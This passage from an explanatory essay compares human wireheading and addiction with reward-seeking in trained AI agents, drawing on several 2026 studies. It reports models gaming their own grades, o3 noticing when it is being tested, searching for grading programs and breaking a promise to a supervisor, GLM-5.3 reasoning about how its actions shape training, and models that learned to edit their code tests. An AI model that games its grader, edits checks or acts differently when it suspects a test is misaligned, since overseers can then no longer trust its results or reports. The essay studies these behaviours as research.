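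The two values still add up to 1, so the next correct verdict produces no prediction error and doesn't undo the change. Each further pair of mistakes moves a quarter of the value remaining in "the code works" to "the grader accepts it". After five pairs, "the code works" is worth about 0.24 and "the grader accepts it" about 0.76. Real networks don't follow this rule, and the calculation assumes that the model represents acceptance each time. But it shows how blocking could fail in a long training run with a faulty grader, even for a model that at first valued only the task.

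### What the learner can reach

A training program computes reward as a number, holds it in memory and uses it to adjust the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how the agent behaves. An agent that could act on the computer running that program might change the formula, feed it false readings or overwrite the stored number, with no unpleasant side effects. A brain doesn't store its reward as a number in one place. To raise the signal directly, a person needs a drug, a surgeon or years of practice, and the results are imprecise. For example, the Tübingen patient's anxiety came back at 5 volts.

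Easy access to the reward signal makes wireheading more likely for an AI agent than for a person. People may refrain partly because their signal is hard to reach, and that obstacle would not restrain an agent with easy access. But access alone does not give an agent a motive to wirehead, and an agent in a closed test environment may have no way to reach its signal.

Byrnes imagines an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. He expects it to want the button pressed, and to take control of the button if it can. But it would not necessarily want to open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it understood the wiring perfectly. It would get addicted if it ever did so, but it would judge the plan by its current values, and shorting the wire would destroy what it cares about and stop it from caring.

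A critic objects that an agent would care about the reward button itself only within a narrow range of intelligence. A very simple agent might be satisfied with a video of someone pressing the button, a smarter one would care about the real button, and a slightly smarter one still would care about the wire instead. Byrnes answers that an agent that keeps learning would lose interest in the video after finding that it brought no reward, just as a depressed woman stops putting on jazz once she no longer enjoys it.

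That reply works for the video but not for the wire, because shorting the wire does bring reward. The agent is safe only as long as it never tries shorting it. Most people have likewise avoided cocaine by never trying it, but they can learn the danger from what it did to others. Turner advises keeping the button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do, much as parents keep cocaine out of a crib.

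### Tiring of the reward

Olds's rats with electrodes in the septal area slowed down when they could press the lever all day. A trained AI agent's reward is a number in a computer, which doesn't have to lose its effect in this way. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) consider an agent that can always take an action yielding the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most some amount below 1. They prove that the agent maximizes its total reward by taking that action every time, however much it discounts the future.

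With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, while honest work worth 0.8 each time totals 8. The proof leaves out satiety. If satiety makes each press worth half as much as the one before, the presses total 1 + 0.45 + 0.2025 + …, or about 1.8, and honest work is far better.

People also have several drives that interrupt one another. Someone enjoying one reward eventually gets hungry, sleepy or lonely, while an agent trained on a single number may have no competing drives. So the evidence from people probably makes wireheading look more self-limiting than it would be for a program. However, the proof is about the plan that would earn the most reward, and an agent that isn't looking for such a plan may never adopt it.

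### Learning that stops

A person keeps learning throughout life, so each press of a button that delivers reward can make the button more attractive. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it. If such a model obtained a high reward after release, its weights would stay the same, so it could not become addicted the way a drug user does. It could still act on a drive it acquired during training, and its developers could later train it on records of what it did.

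Turner's dog owner avoids the button because she fears how pressing it would change her. An agent that knew its weights were fixed would not have this reason for restraint.

During training, an agent may have a reason to pursue reward that has no close human parallel. Even if it wants something else entirely, it might aim for high scores so that training preserves what it wants. Byrnes illustrates this with a woman whose genes make her want as many raspberries eaten as possible. To keep that desire during her lifetime, she should avoid drugs that would make her stop caring about raspberries, but to preserve it through evolution, she should have many children, who will inherit it. Training that updates an agent only at the end of each task is more like evolution than like learning within a lifetime.

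There is now some evidence that models can reason this way. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that in standard tests run by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the Chinese language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape later models. For example, it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and it took this into account in deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the test scenarios did not mention training.

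The model treated reward as something that changes behaviour, which is closer to Turner's view of reward than to the view of an agent that craves it, so this is not wireheading. In these examples, the model also seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could protect bad goals. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of earlier habits of thinking about graders and rewards.

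If that guess is right, an agent might begin by pursuing reward and later treat it as a way to control what it becomes. A few people do something similar. A doctor who takes naltrexone, for example, is controlling what she will learn from future rewards, but by blocking the signal rather than earning more of it.

### Felt pleasure

Drug users, meditators and patients who asked for more current mostly talked about how the experience felt, or about relief. None of them clearly valued the neural event itself. If the weak drive many people have is toward pleasure rather than the neural signal, and an AI agent feels nothing, the human cases give us no reason to expect even a weak drive in the agent.

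But an agent without feelings would also lack something that keeps people from valuing the bare signal. People can compare the signal with the pleasure and see that they care about the pleasure. An agent that feels nothing has no pleasure to compare with its reward signal. An agent could also learn from text to act like someone who wants praise or good marks, whether or not it feels anything when it gets them. Nobody knows whether language models have feelings, so the human evidence is less relevant to them, and we don't know which way to correct it.

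### Planning for reward

Much of the disagreement about Turner's essay concerns what kind of agent he had in mind. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every world a computer could simulate and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward and keep it. The target view is true of AIXI because AIXI pursues reward by definition. Turner denies that real training produces anything like AIXI, even in the limit. In 2023 he added a note restricting his essay to methods that strengthen or weaken an agent's tendencies directly, without building a model of the world to plan with.

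A critic answered that such methods can still produce agents that plan. He described two networks that learn to choose between a left lever, which gives a reward of 1, and a right lever, which gives 0. The first is a simple network with no memory. If the trainer stops training it and swaps the rewards, it keeps choosing left indefinitely because it has learned only a habit. The second network receives a record of its past rewards and is trained by the same method, but over many swaps. Once its weights are fixed, it responds to a new swap by trying the lever that used to be rewarded perhaps five times, getting nothing, and changing to the other one.

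The network with a memory has learned a procedure for finding reward, even though its training method involves no planning. This weakens arguments that use the training method to show that agents won't pursue reward. But the example doesn't show whether the network wants reward or whatever the working lever provides. A diner who wants good food is also following her rewards when she stops going to a restaurant after five bad meals.

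Planning makes wireheading more likely only if the agent scores its plans by predicted reward. An agent that scores an imagined future by how much trash is in the cans would have no reason to overwrite its reward signal, however well it could imagine the future. People seem to judge plans in both ways. One researcher who has studied dopamine thinks people pursue reward but do it badly. In his view, they refuse the experience machine because the thought of a grieving family is so vivid that it outweighs all the pleasures they would gain. He expects more capable planners, human or artificial, to pursue reward more consistently.

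The surveys partly support him, since more people accepted the machine once their family and friends were out of reach, but about a third still refused. It is also unclear that people who reason better care more about reward, since most philosophers would stay out of the machine.

### The amount of training

Turner has also considered an agent trained on many kinds of task. Solving mazes strengthens its thoughts about mazes and writing sonnets strengthens its thoughts about sonnets, but both could strengthen a thought such as "do whatever scores well". He adds that training would equally favour doing the tasks themselves, so this does not settle whether the agent would come to value the score.

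Other researchers think training pressure favours the pursuit of reward in the long run. A model that understands its situation can do well on almost any task by working out what the grader rewards. Where the grader makes mistakes, this model will outscore one that simply tries to do the task. Companies are also using more and more reinforcement training, and we can learn little from the human cases about the effect of so much practice at satisfying a scoring program. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common.

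### Models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting gave two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, direct control of their reward. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. They trained for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, the reward was the true score for the answer.
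- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the true score.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama controlled its reward on the summaries, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grades were too high by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. So about 0.37 of the inflation comes from controlling the reward, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. On the film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, self-rewarding models inflated their grades by only about 0.20.

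Mistral kept 0.75 accuracy on arithmetic while inflating its grades. A learner can evidently take the easy reward and still do much of the work, as many drug users do.

Africa and Ting call this wireheading. The term fits, since the models produced their own reward directly. But the result doesn't show that either model valued reward or knew that reward was involved. Training strengthened whatever output came before a high reward, and a high grade always came before one. The experiment confirms that a direct route to reward becomes attractive once a learner has stumbled on it, which Turner and Byrnes both accept.

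### Models that think about the grader

Larger models do have ideas about reward, and some express them in the long passage of reasoning that many current models produce before they answer. In March 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described how this reasoning changed during part of the reinforcement training of its model o3, before any safety training. The researchers use the word "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the scenario given to the model, as when a player in a role-playing game uses knowledge that her character wouldn't have.

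Metagaming became more common as the training went on. On tests of whether the model would behave well, the share of samples in which it said it was probably in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training had included no such tests. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the rise, since in one scenario metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its files for a grading program more often.

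Further training before release reduced metagaming only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent in a scenario with an impossible coding task, but from 54.9 to 2.7 percent in one that tempted the model to falsify records. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight in the second scenario or only stopped writing about it. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03 percent of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

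What a model writes about its grader may not determine how it acts. Addiction researchers have the same difficulty with cocaine users' reports about a dose.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and observing what the model did. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on those beliefs.

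Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of code, while company leaders prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI model behaves, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared the styles they used.

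They needed the second party because of a flaw in their early experiments. A model told only that the grader likes a certain style might adopt that style because it infers that users like it too. When the grader and the users disagree, the model can satisfy only one of them.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or the company's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified all three. On three other sets of tasks, it misjudged the version trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers suspect that the training had not worked well on this version.

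They then tested four saved copies of o3 from different points in its training, all from before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, company leaders or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed much less during training. If later copies were only better at absorbing documents, we would expect those results to have grown as well.

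The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The researchers told some copies of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leaders want honesty, and told other copies the reverse.

| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
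|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late copy broke its promises about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. Most of the change came from the documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. After reading those, it almost never broke a promise. Its good behaviour depended on its belief about the grader as much as its bad behaviour did.

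Byrnes read about cocaine and felt nothing, while this model read about a grader and changed its behaviour. The early copy, which had been through far less reinforcement learning than the later one, changed much less after reading the same kind of documents. The documents described what its grader rewarded, and the extra training seems to have given the later copy a drive to act on that information. The later copy is more like a regular cocaine user who reads about a new place to buy the drug than like Byrnes. The credit view would predict this, because it holds that a description can direct a drive but only contact with reward can create one.

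Training models to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing tests of their code, and both learned to edit the tests. On one question of coding style, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the average shift was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the cheating version. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating versions had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

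The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. Models did not always recall the planted facts while they worked, so a small shift could mean either a weak drive or a forgotten document. Højmark and colleagues also did not check widely for other changes that the documents might have caused. Still, they changed a model's belief about what brings reward, set it against something else the model might care about, and measured what happened, which nobody has done with people.

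### Gaming a grader and valuing the signal

A model that does what its grader scores highly may have several goals. We can tell these goals apart as we did with the woman and her sweets, by asking which outcome the model would choose if it could not have them all.

| Outcome | What the model values if it prefers this outcome |
|---|---|
| The code works, but a faulty test rejects it and the reward is low | The task |
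| The code is broken, but the grader accepts it, and an error then records a low reward | The grader's approval |
| The grader rejects the code, but the computer records a high reward and then discards it before updating the weights | The recorded number |
| The grader rejects the code and the recorded reward is low, but the weights change as if it had been high | The strengthening of its own behaviour |

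The last two rows are closest to valuing the reward signal. A model in the second row is more like a student who wants good marks, who may study only what the examiner likes or look for a copy of the exam without caring about any event in her brain. Models have exploited weaknesses in tests to find out how they would be scored, and a model that wants to pass could do this too.

Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences in conflict with those of users and developers. This separated the first row from the other three as a group, but it did not separate the grader's approval from the recorded number or the change in the weights. The invented documents always described what a grader likes, so a model pursuing any of these three would have followed the grader's preferences.

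Some transcripts read more as if the model wants reward itself. In one that OpenAI published, the model reasoned that it had to choose its answer to "maximize final reward". But OpenAI notes that the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. People are often just as vague when they say they want a dopamine hit.

The model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal from being trained away. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure does not distinguish the two, and OpenAI doubts that the reasoning it studied can be classified definitively. An agent that pursues reward only to protect another goal would stop once its scores could no longer affect that goal, whereas in addiction the pursuit continues after the reasons for it are gone.

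Researchers could find out by extending the method to plant the belief that, for a certain type of task, the grader still judges each answer but the computer discards the verdicts before they affect training. A model that wanted approval would keep trying to please the grader, while one that wanted the recorded reward or its effects would stop. The planted belief would have to be convincing, because capable models often recognise a direct question as a test. When asked to choose between a grader's preference and a user's, one model chose the user's because, it said, graders would reward that choice.
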